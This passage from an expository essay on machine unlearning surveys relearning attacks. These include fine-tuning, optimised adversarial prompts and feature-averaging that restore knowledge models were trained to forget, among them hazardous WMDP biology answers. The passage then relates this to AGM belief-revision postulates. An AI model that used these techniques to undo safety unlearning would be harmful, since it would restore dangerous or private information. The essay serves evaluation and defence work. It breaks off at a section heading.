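The control also has to resemble the unlearned model in everything except the forgotten data. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of neural speech models, the adoptee models trained on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. They later relearned German faster than controls that had also switched to French, but from English. If the controls had trained only on French, the adoptee models' advantage might have come from having learned any earlier language. A retrained model is usually a close match, but less so if the forget set is a large part of the training data, because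 the retrained model has then learned less in general.

### Forgotten pictures of aeroplanes

Siddiqui and colleagues chose small image classifiers because the comparison is hard to make with language models. It is often unclear which texts to leave out when retraining a language model, and the model's answers depend on the question's wording and on what it can infer from other texts. For a classifier, the forget set is a list of pictures, retraining takes a few hours on one graphics card, and each answer is either right or wrong.

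They trained a network called ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then made it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. Finally, they fine-tuned it for ten passes at a low learning rate, using a relearn set that contained only retained pictures.

The network recognised about half of the forgotten aeroplanes after unlearning and nearly all of them after fine-tuning. This happened with several quite different methods, including SCRUB, which trains a network to differ from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere, and Circuit Breakers, which, like RMU, alters internal representations. The retrained network stayed at about half throughout, so the relearning gap was about 50 points.

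Before the fine-tuning, these methods seemed to have worked because their accuracy on the forget set was close to the retrained network's. A simple membership inference attack was right 51.6% of the time against SCRUB and 52.2% against the retrained network, where guessing would score 50%. If the gap after fine-tuning recurs from run to run, it also rules out any useful statistical guarantee. In the (ε, δ) definition, let R be the set of networks that recognise more than 75% of the forgotten aeroplanes after this fine-tuning. SCRUB's networks would nearly always be in R and retrained ones almost never, so δ would have to be close to 1.

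The result depends heavily on which pictures the network has to forget. Siddiqui and colleagues used published scores of how typical each picture is of its class, and the 500 aeroplanes were among the least typical. When they chose the most typical aeroplanes instead, the retrained network recognised essentially all of them without having seen them. The gap cannot exceed 100% minus the retrained network's accuracy, so almost no gap was possible. Aeroplanes chosen at random gave almost the same result, because most pictures are typical.

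A relearning test can therefore reveal leftover knowledge only about examples that a model has to memorise, those with high memorisation scores in Feldman's sense. This limitation matters less than it may seem, because forgetting an example changes little if the model would get it right anyway, and people with unusual records probably have the most to lose from a model that memorises them.

When the forget set held 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, the retrained network did even worse on them, and many unlearned networks again reached nearly 100% after fine-tuning. The results were similar with a larger network and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Siddiqui and colleagues give exact figures for Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, where the forget set was also made up of atypical pictures.

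| Accuracy on the forget set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on retained pictures | After adding 10 forgotten pictures to the relearn set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| Retrained | 67.5% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| Difference | 18.2 points | 29.9 points | 30.0 points |

More than half of the final difference existed before the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed SCRUB's failure here, whereas on CIFAR-10 only the attack revealed it. The new methods Siddiqui and colleagues propose left smaller differences.

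### Why harmless data brings knowledge back

To explain why training a language model on other data can bring back what it has forgotten, the BLUR researchers pointed to shared subject matter, and Yoon and colleagues to shared sentence form. The evidence for sentence form is strongest in the TOFU experiment, where training on questions about other authors' names restored the forgotten names and training on further questions about the forgotten authors did not. On the 0-to-1 scale of similarity in form to the target questions, the successful relearning set scored 0.45 and the unsuccessful one 0.23.

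Fresh learning is also a very unlikely explanation for that experiment's result, even without a retrained model for comparison. The successful relearn set never mentioned the forgotten authors, and an answer counted only if it contained the author's full name. No model is likely to guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a date and place of birth, so the name must have been in the weights.

To see how it came back, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into its template, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City, Kuwait … is", and the keyword, which is the name itself. They then computed

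loss ratio = (average loss on template tokens) / (average loss on keyword tokens).

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. The model mostly learned to avoid the standard phrase that recurs across the forget set, and it suppressed the names themselves less. Fine-tuning on other authors' names taught it the phrase again, and the forgotten names came back too. The gradients fit this account. In the unlearned model, questions about other authors' names produced a gradient in much the same direction as the forgotten questions did, so training on either partly trained the model on the other.

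When Yoon and colleagues varied the form of the forget-set questions before unlearning, the ratio settled near 1. After 50 steps of unlearning, the same attack no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to keep, as the overlap between its answers about retained authors and the correct answers rose from 0.10 to 0.41.

They are less convincing when they extend the explanation to BLUR. For Harry Potter, the relearn sets made up of text about the books, text about wizards in general and lorem ipsum had similarity scores of 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182. They argue that these nearly equal scores explain why all three sets worked about equally well. But the scores come from counting changed characters, and even unrelated passages share some letters. Lorem ipsum shares neither the subject nor the sentence form of a question about Harry Potter. More likely, the unlearning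 was so shallow that almost any training undid it. Not all unlearning is undone so easily, since gibberish restored almost nothing in Hu and colleagues' WMDP experiment.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found a result that neither explanation accounts for. They replaced the retained pictures in the relearn set with test pictures of the same ten classes, which the network had never seen. The new pictures had the same subjects and form, but the network recovered the forgotten pictures less fully, especially when the relearn set contained few or none of them. Recovery therefore seems to depend partly on the network having previously learned the relearn set alongside the forgotten examples. Siddiqui and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that a network trained repeatedly on documents in a fixed order begins to recover a document shortly before it appears again.

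Relearning probably works through several mechanisms, so testing with only one kind of relearn set is risky. A tester who had used only further facts about the forgotten authors would have passed a model whose unlearning could be undone by training on other authors' names.

### When the test teaches the answer

A relearn set can improve a model's performance on held-out targets that the model never saw, though testers often assume it can't. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), shows this. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the TOFU authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known any of the answers. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though by their account these questions were about different people from those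 in the fine-tuning questions.

They blame accidental patterns in the dataset. A model might learn that the longest option is usually right, or it might get better at answering multiple-choice questions. In terms of the relearning gap, they measured what a model gains without any leftover knowledge. Without a retrained model to measure and subtract that gain, a tester may mistake all of it for leftover knowledge.

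Prompts can also teach. One attack looks for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. In earlier work it had reached nearly 55% on the roughly 1,300 biology questions in WMDP. Counting two bits for each right answer, Feng and colleagues estimate that this takes

1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits.

With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry

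100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits,

so the answers might have been in the prompt instead of the model. Their estimate of what the string would need to carry is too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. By Fano's inequality, 55% accuracy takes only about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits in all.

But a prompt can have room for the answers without containing them. The attackers had optimised theirs on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to the others would have got into it. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to put answers into a prompt deliberately. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and used seven of the questions to find a prompt for it. When they gave this prompt to the original model, which hadn't had that training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests that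 a prompt can carry answers, but the original model had never unlearned anything, so the prompt may only have helped it use knowledge it already had.

The question format can mislead in either direction. With the adversarial prompt, the unlearned model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar split, especially on models unlearned with NPO. They restored the original accuracy when the testers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the relearn set matched the format of the unlearning data. A tester who picks the wrong format may therefore miss knowledge the model still has.

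Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results in several formats and state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model. They admit that nobody can yet measure this well. The budget matters most where no retrained model exists, as with the facts from pretraining that Deeb and Roger recovered.

A fair test would put the unlearned and retrained models through the same fine-tuning and search equally hard for the best result from each. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery often peaks partway through training and then declines. A tester who reports the unlearned model's peak but the retrained model's final score exaggerates the gap between them.

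### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether the model keeps its other abilities and whether a little training brings back the forgotten material. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance collapses on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if relearning restores nearly all of the original performance on the forget set.

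| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained abilities survive | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
| Retained abilities collapse | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

They regard irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting as the ideal, and report only one case that seems to qualify. Most of their experiments used two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with scientific abstracts, code and maths problems as the material to forget. A single unlearning request usually led to reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. For example, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained data lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of relearning raised it to about 77%.

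Longer series of requests did more damage. With moderate settings, gradient ascent and training on random labels made performance collapse on both sets, but relearning restored it, so the collapse had not destroyed what the model knew. In other runs, the model remained poor at everything even after relearning.

This classification is useful for describing damage, but it doesn't distinguish suppression from removal. After a single request, the relearn set was the whole forget set. A retrained model would also do well on the forget set after training on it, so a perfectly unlearned model would count as reversible, just like a failed one. To count as irreversible, a model would have to be unable to learn the material again, which is more than removal requires.

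Xu and colleagues' experiments with other relearn sets are more informative. After repeated unlearning requests, they also fine-tuned models on the same amount of retained data or unrelated text, and performance improved more slowly than with the forget set. A retrained model should gain little from unrelated text, so gains from it are better evidence of leftover knowledge, though they may also come from a damaged model recovering its general abilities.

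Xu and colleagues also compared the models' hidden representations before and after unlearning, and found them largely intact after a single request. They point out that a small change near the output layer can greatly lower accuracy while leaving earlier layers almost unchanged. But the original model is an awkward reference, because a retrained model would be trained on nearly all the same data and so would also resemble it in most ways.

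*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) instead compares an unlearned model with the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. This comparison is close to the (ε, δ) definition, applied to a model's internal representations. Some unlearned models whose outputs suggested successful forgetting represented data differently from retrained models. Such a mismatch does not by itself show that the forgotten data is still in the model, since clumsy unlearning may also distort representations.

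Probes give more direct evidence, but they need the same control. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports a case in which SCRUB reduced a network's output accuracy to zero, while a linear probe on the same network scored about 75%. However, a probe learns from labelled examples, and a network can have features that separate a class from the others even if it never trained on that class. The result counts against SCRUB only to the extent that the probe scores higher than it would on a retrained network.

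### Why a failed attack proves less

If the control is fair, a large relearning gap shows that the unlearned model's weights contain information about the held-out targets that the retrained model's weights lack. A gap of zero shows only that one attack found no such information, and proving removal would require ruling out every possible attack.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, give an example from class unlearning, in which an image classifier has to forget a whole class, such as one person's face. They first tried fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten pictures, the kind of attack that works on language models. It mostly failed. The forgotten class partly returned for only one unlearning method, and there the attack seriously damaged the network's general performance.

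They then tried an attack that needs no training at all. A classifier turns a picture x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x), and its last layer holds another list, w, for each class. To score a class, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Ha and colleagues noticed that pictures of a forgotten class still had similar features, although the last layer no longer recognised them. So they took k forgotten pictures and averaged their features:

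p = (φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_k)) / k.

In one version of the attack, they rescaled p to length 1, called the result ŵ, and replaced the forgotten class's list with

α · ŵ + (1 − α) · w.

Here α is between 0 and 1, and they chose it so that accuracy on the other classes fell by no more than 1%. This restored the forgotten class for a range of unlearning methods, and a single picture could be enough. As Ha and colleagues say, the failure of the fine-tuning attacks "does not imply safety". Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast between attacks on language models. After repeated requests had made a model collapse, fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, but adversarial prompts, quantization and showing the model five examples from the forget set did not.

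The averaging attack also needs a control. Averaging features comes from few-shot learning, where the aim is to recognise new classes from a handful of examples, so a good network never trained on a person's face might also recognise it after such an attack. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, warn that an attack with labelled pictures of the forgotten class may teach the network a new category instead of recovering the old one.

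Their own attack replaces the features of real pictures with random lists of numbers, which the last layer classifies. For each class that the network still recognises, they keep the most confidently classified lists with their labels unchanged, and relabel the least confidently classified ones as the forgotten class. The relabelled lists tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where traces of the forgotten class may remain. They then train only the last layer on all these lists and test the network on real pictures.

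Dehghani and colleagues prove a condition under which this helps. Let s be the average of the relabelled lists and f the average features of real pictures from the forgotten class. On average, the relabelled lists' part in one training step raises the forgotten class's score relative to another class if

s · f > |r|,

where r is an error term from an approximation in the proof. Roughly, the made-up lists have to point in the same direction as the real features. The proof also runs in only one direction. If the condition fails, the class may still come back.

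They score each network on how much of the forgotten class returns and how well it keeps the other classes, then subtract the score of a matched retrained network. On three image datasets and three kinds of network, several recent unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the retrained network did. For the others, the recovery is not evidence of leftover knowledge, although they too would have failed a test without a retrained network for comparison.

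An unlearned model can also relearn less than a retrained one. *UNO* (2025) compares relearning in unlearned and retrained image generators, using 20 forgotten examples and 50 training steps. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten digit than the retrained model did. On photographs of faces, the forgotten attribute came back more readily in one type of unlearned generator than in its retrained counterpart. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable.

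A negative gap can reveal the secret, just as an unusually low probability can, even though it may look like especially thorough removal. If a model readily learns any month for Ben's birthday except June, an attacker can find the right month by trying to teach it each one in turn.

How much a failed attack should reassure anyone depends on how often it finds knowledge that is really there. Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has kept the forgotten knowledge or lost it. Let s now be the chance that her attack finds the knowledge if it is there, and f the chance of a false alarm if it is not. After a failed attack, the probability that the knowledge is still there is

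(1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − f)).

With a weak attack (s = 0.3) and a good control (f = 0.05), a failure lowers this probability only from 50% to 42%, while a success raises it to 86%. With a strong attack (s = 0.9), a failure lowers it to about 10%. Using a retrained model as the control keeps f low but doesn't measure s.

To estimate s, a tester can hide knowledge in a model and see whether the attack recovers it, as Deeb and Roger did with some of their invented birthdays. But the estimate applies only to knowledge hidden in the same way. Ha and colleagues tried fine-tuning attacks that had worked on language models, and these failed to recover forgotten classes that a simple average could restore.

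## Whether forgotten knowledge should return: the Recovery postulate

A tester who teaches an unlearned model Ana's birthday counts it as a failure if the model then also gives Ben's. AGM's Recovery postulate seems to ask for the opposite. It requires an agent who gives up a belief p and later accepts it again to get back everything she believed before:

K ⊆ (K÷p)+p.

An agent can therefore meet all six AGM postulates and still fail a relearning test.

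### Why AGM asks for Recovery

The reason for Recovery is that an agent who gives up a belief should lose as little else as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, then believes it again, and seems to be back where she started. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016), in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, trace the principle to a 1982 paper by Gärdenfors, who thought it reasonable to require that all the old beliefs come back in such a case.

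Recovery holds for every partial meet contraction of a belief set, and the proof shows what the agent has to keep. If she believes q, her belief set K also contains p→q, because K contains everything that follows from q.

The proof depends on the fact that p→q never helps to imply p. Suppose a belief set X implies p once we add p→q to it. Then X contains (p→q)→p, which is equivalent to p because it is true whenever p is true and false whenever p is false. So X already contained p.

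When the agent contracts K by p, each remainder is a maximal subset of K that does not imply p. If a remainder lacked p→q, adding p→q would therefore make it imply p. But then the remainder would already have implied p, which no remainder does. Every remainder therefore contains p→q, and so does K÷p, whichever remainders the selection function picks. When the agent accepts p again, she can infer q from p and p→q. If p is a logical truth, K÷p is K and there is nothing to prove.

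Under Recovery, an agent who gives up p keeps a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for every q she used to believe. If she later accepts p again, she can use these conditionals to derive her old beliefs.

### Learning one birthday and getting back two

Suppose a developer wants to remove both birthdays and leave no trace of either. The agent then has to give up a∨b, the claim that at least one of them is right, because a and b each imply it. This claim is false in only one case, the one in which both birthdays are wrong. The agent has to admit that case, and the postulates do not let her admit any other. The selection function has only one remainder to pick, so

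K÷(a∨b) = Cn({a↔b}).

The agent now believes neither birthday. But she still believes that they are either both right or both wrong, so she gets Ben's back as soon as she learns Ana's:

Cn({a↔b})+a = Cn({a, b}).

The same happens with longer lists. If an agent knows 200 birthdays and gives up the claim that at least one of them is right, she still believes that either all of them are right or none are. If she then relearns any one birthday, she recovers the other 199.

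*Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting without AGM's postulates but reaches the same result here. In its model, an agent forgets a statement by adding copies of the situations she considers possible, altered just enough to make the statement false. Making a∨b false requires making both a and b false, so if she started out knowing both birthdays, she still knows a↔b afterwards. The problem therefore seems to come from changing as little as possible, which other theories besides AGM also do.

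The agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the birthdays one at a time. Each step satisfies Recovery, but she can end up with only logical truths, and then learning a doesn't bring back b. She may instead keep a→b, in which case learning a does bring back b. So for a list of separate facts, Recovery allows relearning one fact to bring back another but doesn't always require it.

Recovery does require that relearning one fact bring back the others when the agent has given up a general claim that each of the facts implies. Suppose an agent knows several recipes for a toxin, each of which implies that someone could make the toxin at home. If she gives up that general claim, she must also give up every recipe. If she later learns any one of the recipes, she accepts the general claim again, and Recovery requires that she regain all the others.

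Deeb and Roger's relearning attack, which trains a model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others, has the same structure. An agent that had given up the whole list by giving up one disjunction would answer every held-out question correctly after learning a single fact. A retrained model would still guess, so the relearning gap would be as large as possible.

This similarity is only structural and doesn't mean that a network's weights store biconditionals. In both cases, one obstacle may hold back many facts, and learning one fact would remove it for all of them. The agent's obstacle is her doubt about whether any of the birthdays is right. The network's might be a habit of withholding dates, or of avoiding a stock phrase that introduces the answers.

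The analogy fails when a model is trained on data it was supposed to keep. Adding a belief that an agent already holds changes nothing (K+q = K whenever q is in K), so Recovery cannot explain why training on retained data brings back forgotten knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers recovered forgotten aeroplanes after training on retained pictures, and Yoon and colleagues' language models recovered forgotten names after training on questions about retained authors.

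A researcher could also test for the conditional directly, by telling an unlearned model in the prompt when Ana was born and then asking when Ben was. The AGM agent would answer "June". If the unlearned model gave that answer much more often than a retrained one, its knowledge of Ben's birthday would depend on Ana's roughly as a→b describes.

### Cleopatra's children and George's crimes

Philosophers objected to Recovery long before anyone tested unlearned models. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two of the standard counterexamples.

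In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. It seems reasonable for her to believe this without again believing that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, but Recovery requires her to believe in both. The logic is the same as for Ana and Ben, with "Cleopatra had a child" in place of a∨b.

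In the other, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she has to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer too. She then learns that he is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal. By Recovery she must again believe that he is a mass murderer, because she has kept the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer" throughout.

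A conditional like this can reveal a secret even if nobody teaches the agent anything. Suppose she gives up the belief that Ana was born in the first half of the year. She also has to give up a, but Recovery requires her to keep "if Ana was born in the first half of the year, she was born in May". So she still rules out January to April and June. Anyone who can find out which months she considers possible will see that May is the only one left from the first half of the year.

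These examples have not settled the dispute, partly because Recovery makes no difference to much of what AGM is for. Makinson (1987), in *On the status of the postulate of recovery*, introduced the term "withdrawal" for removing beliefs without requiring Recovery. Booth, Chopra and colleagues, in *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)*, apply the term to any operation that meets the other five postulates, and note that AGM's method of revision works equally well with or without Recovery. When an agent gives up ¬p to add p, the beliefs that Recovery makes her keep are conditionals that begin "if ¬p", which all follow from p anyway.

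Many withdrawals can therefore produce the same revisions, and of these, a withdrawal that satisfies Recovery keeps the most. To see why, let ÷ satisfy Recovery and let ⊖ be another withdrawal with the same revisions. Suppose q is in K⊖p.

1. Withdrawals add no beliefs, so q was in K. By Recovery, p→q is in K÷p.
2. Since q is in K⊖p, it is also in the result of revising K by ¬p. Both operations give that same result, so q is in (K÷p)+¬p, which means that ¬p→q is in K÷p.
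3. Together, p→q and ¬p→q imply q, so q is in K÷p.

÷ keeps everything that ⊖ keeps. The choice between them matters only if the agent gives up a belief without replacing it, as in unlearning. Recovery therefore matters more in unlearning than in most of the problems for which logicians designed AGM.

Whether Recovery is plausible also depends on how one interprets contraction. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) interprets it through the "if" sentences that an agent accepts, and finds Recovery "entirely natural" on that reading. But the paper allows that Recovery may be open to question if contraction is an actual change of belief in response to some input. Unlearning is an actual change to a model, so this defence gives little support to Recovery here.

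### Beliefs held in their own right

It is odd to protect the conditionals that bring beliefs back. The reader believed that Cleopatra had a son if and only if she had a daughter only because this followed from statements in the book. In a belief set, such by-products have the same status as any other belief.

A belief base leaves them out. It contains only the sentences that the agent holds in their own right, and when one of these goes, whatever depended on it goes too. Partial meet contraction works on a base as it does on a belief set, except that the remainders are now subsets of the base. Three bases that imply exactly the same things about Ana and Ben behave differently:

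| Belief base | After giving up a | After giving up a∨b | Does learning a then bring back b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {b} | empty | No |
| {a∧b} | empty | empty | No |
| {a, a↔b} | {a↔b} | {a↔b} | Yes |

In the last column, the agent has given up a∨b. The base {a, b} does what a developer would want. Giving up Ana's birthday leaves Ben's alone, and after giving up both, the agent can learn one without getting back the other. With {a∧b}, the agent holds both birthdays as a single belief, so it loses Ben's when it gives up Ana's. With {a, a↔b}, learning a restores b because the agent held the link between them as a separate belief.

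Sometimes an agent has a reason to believe such a link. If she knows that Ana and Carla were born in the same month, she should be able to infer Carla's birth month from Ana's birthday. A retrained model that still contained the link could make the same inference, so the inference would not be evidence of leftover knowledge.

Belief bases also handle an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from Isaac Levi. An agent believes that a coin was tossed and that it landed heads. To consider how it might have landed, she sets aside the belief that it was tossed, then supposes again that it was. With a belief set, Recovery makes her conclude that it landed heads. A base avoids this because removing "tossed" also removes "heads", which implies a toss, and adding "tossed" back does not restore "heads".

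For belief bases, a postulate called Relevance takes the place of Recovery in preventing needless losses. *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (2017), which credits it to Hansson, explains that an agent should give up a sentence only if it helps to imply the one she wants to remove. In the base {a, b}, Ben's birthday does not help to imply Ana's, so it has to stay.

A belief base resembles a set of training documents, and contracting it resembles deleting some of them and retraining. The base {a∧b} is like one document that gives both birthdays. But a developer can't simply apply the method to a trained model, because she has only the model's answers, which are more like a belief set, and several bases could produce the same answers. Radić and colleagues' threshold classifiers had the same problem, since the right result of unlearning depended on training data that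 one could not infer from the classifier alone.

### Trying to do without Recovery

One could instead keep belief sets and replace Recovery with a condition that sounds more modest. A natural candidate is core-retainment, which says that an agent may drop a belief only if it contributes in some way to the one she is giving up. In symbols, if q is in K but not in K÷p, there must be some belief set K′ ⊆ K such that

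p ∉ K′ but p ∈ K′+q.

Core-retainment implies Recovery on belief sets, although it looks weaker. As the proof above showed, p→q never helps to imply p, so under core-retainment the agent must keep it. Since she keeps p→q for each of her old beliefs q, relearning p restores them all. When she gives up a∨b, for instance, she must keep a→b, so learning Ana's birthday still restores Ben's.

*Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) finds that Recovery also follows from Relevance, even in a logic that tolerates contradictions, and notes that this tendency to reappear has been called the "pertinacity of recovery". *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues that the core-retainment result supports Recovery, because it is hard to find another way to require that an agent keep beliefs unrelated to the one she gave up. This argument is not very persuasive for unlearning. Core-retainment implies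 Recovery because a belief set contains p→q for every q the agent believes, however little reason she has to care about that conditional. Belief bases satisfy a similar condition without these extra conditionals.

Fermé (1998) constructs operations on belief sets that violate Recovery in *On the Logic of Theory Change*. The best known such operation is severe withdrawal, which Rott and Pagnucco (1997) defend in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*. In a severe withdrawal, an agent giving up p keeps another belief q only if q itself is more entrenched than p, whereas Gärdenfors's rule requires only that p∨q be more entrenched than p.

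Rott and Pagnucco argue that an agent should treat equally plausible possibilities alike. Suppose an agent thinks she is as likely to be wrong about Ana's birthday as about Ben's, and less likely to be wrong about both. When she gives up a, AGM has her admit the case in which she is wrong only about Ana's birthday but still rule out the equally plausible case in which she is wrong only about Ben's. Severe withdrawal has her admit both cases, which leaves her with Cn({a∨b}). If she gives up a∨b instead, severe withdrawal leaves her with only logical truths, and learning Ana's birthday does not bring back Ben's.

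The result depends on her ranking. If both birthdays came from the same doubtful list, she might think it more likely that both are wrong than that just one is. Severe withdrawal by a∨b would then leave her with a↔b, and relearning Ana's birthday would bring back Ben's. This seems reasonable here, because confirming one entry gives her some reason to trust the rest of the list.

But severe withdrawal makes agents forget far too much. It has a property called expulsiveness, which means that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, there is at least one that the agent can't give up without also losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but expulsiveness rules this out.

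In unlearning, the losses would add up quickly. Suppose a model has learned 200 unrelated birthdays, ranked with no ties. A request to forget one of them would also remove every birthday ranked below it. If the model still had all 200, a request to forget one chosen at random would remove about 100 others on average.

Lindström and Rabinowicz suggested a compromise, described by Garapa and colleagues, in which any reasonable contraction keeps at least as much as severe withdrawal and at most as much as AGM contraction. This range is very wide. A Stanford Encyclopedia entry revised in July 2026 still lists finding a plausible belief-set contraction that violates Recovery as an open problem.

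### Forgetting as a loss of vocabulary

Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, proposes that to forget something is to lose the words for it. Let σ be the agent's vocabulary and ρ the part of it to forget. For a belief set K, the result of forgetting is

F(K, ρ) = K ∩ L(σ∖ρ),

where L(σ∖ρ) is the set of all sentences that the agent can form from the rest of her vocabulary. She keeps exactly those of her beliefs that she can still express. Delgrande also gives a version in which she gets her old vocabulary back afterwards, but without any information about the forgotten part.

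In ordinary propositional logic, there is a simple way to compute the result, which goes back to George Boole. To forget a symbol a, take a formula that sums up the agent's beliefs, replace a with "true" in one copy and with "false" in another, and join the copies with "or". For a∧b, this gives

(true ∧ b) ∨ (false ∧ b), which is equivalent to b.

So forgetting a leaves Cn({b}), the result the developer wanted. AGM allowed this result but did not require it, whereas here it is the only one possible. Since the agent believed a, adding it back restores K, so Recovery holds in this case.

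If the agent forgets both symbols, she keeps only logical truths. She loses a∨b, a→b and a↔b because she cannot express them without a and b. If she gets the two symbols back and learns a, she believes a and its consequences, but not b. Delgrande proves that the result is the same whether she forgets the symbols together or one after the other. The order in which a company received deletion requests would therefore not affect the final result. AGM does not guarantee this.

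The effect of forgetting also depends on what counts as a word. In the examples so far, a single symbol stood for the whole sentence "Ana was born in May". In a richer language, the sentence consists of a name, a month and a relation between them, and the agent can forget one of these parts but not the sentence itself. If she forgets the name "Ana", she loses everything she knew about Ana but keeps whatever it implied about other people. For example, if she believed that Ana was born in May and that Ana and Carla share a birth month, she still believes that Carla was born in May.

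Delgrande therefore thinks that a single fact should be removed by contraction rather than forgetting. His example is the belief that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry bushes flower. To remove it by forgetting, someone would have to lose everything she knew about either hummingbirds or salmonberries.

His kind of forgetting suits a person who wants a model to know nothing about her, or a publisher who wants it to forget a fictional world, but it is too drastic for a person who only wants her birthday removed. It also describes a result without giving a method for reaching it in a network, where names and facts are not stored in separate places in the weights.

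### What to ask of an unlearned model

A developer who may need to reverse a correction has some use for Recovery. Suppose Ana disputes the birthday that a company's model gives for her, and the company removes it while it investigates. If the birthday turns out to be right, the company will want to restore it, along with anything else the model lost when it was removed. But the company can usually do this by keeping a copy of the original weights. Recovery would help only if the company could not keep a copy, or if it had trained the model further in the meantime. If the law forbids keeping a copy because it contains Ana's data, the company should not want the unlearned model to preserve the same data in a form that a little training can restore.

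Developers who repair a poisoned model want the removal of a false belief to bring back a true one. Recovery concerns what happens when the agent accepts the removed belief again, so it does not cover this case. Booth and colleagues' theory comes closer because it also drops Inclusion, so giving up a recent report can free an older belief that the report had blocked. On their account, a model that first learned that Mandela was born in South Africa and later that he was born in the United States could return to the first belief when it lost the second.

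If the aim is removal, a developer instead wants Recovery to fail in a particular way. Teaching the model Ana's birthday should not bring back Ben's. Failing Recovery is not enough, because a model that outputs only gibberish fails it too. A developer should not forbid every return of forgotten knowledge either, since the retrained model may also infer some of it from new information.

The retrained model can determine how much should return. Let K_U be the belief set of the unlearned model and K_R that of the retrained one. A better requirement than Recovery would be that, for every forgotten sentence q and every set S of new sentences,

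q ∈ Cn(K_U ∪ S) if and only if q ∈ Cn(K_R ∪ S).

After relearning, an agent should recover only what an agent who never held the forgotten beliefs would learn from the same information. This test is inferred from the logic of contraction and the control used in relearning tests, and is not an established postulate. Suppose a and b each state one person's birthday. An agent left with only a↔b fails, because learning a gives her b, while an agent who never knew either birthday learns only a. An agent who started with the belief base {a, b} and gave up a∨b passes. The test allows Ana's birthday to return when someone teaches it to the model, since the retrained model would learn it too. It also allows Carla's to return with it if both models know that she and Ana share a birth month.

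For networks, the corresponding requirement is that the relearning gap be close to zero for every relearn set that neither contains nor implies the held-out targets, so a clearly negative gap also fails. Recovery was partly meant to protect everything other than the forgotten facts, but this requirement covers only the forgotten facts. The unlearned model must therefore also match the retrained model on the retain set before any relearning begins.

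## Whether a network's knowledge is closed under inference: the Closure postulate

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget that Ana is Cleo's grandmother, and the model no longer states this when asked directly. It still answers that Ana is Dan's mother and that Dan is Cleo's father. A user can work out the forgotten fact from these two answers, and so may the model if it reasons in writing before it answers.

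In AGM, Closure requires that K÷p = Cn(K÷p), so an agent who believes both parent links also believes everything that follows from them. Hase and colleagues note that theories of belief revision typically assume such logically omniscient agents. A direct question is not enough to find out whether a language model has given up a belief, but it is enough for an omniscient agent, because she would still hold the belief if anything else she believed implied it.

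Closure can fail for a network in two ways. The model may store the premises but never draw the conclusion. The statements it affirms then resemble a belief base more than a belief set, and the user has to make the inference. Or the model may no longer be able to give a fact directly but still derive it, without the user's help, from facts it has kept.

### Breaking every derivation

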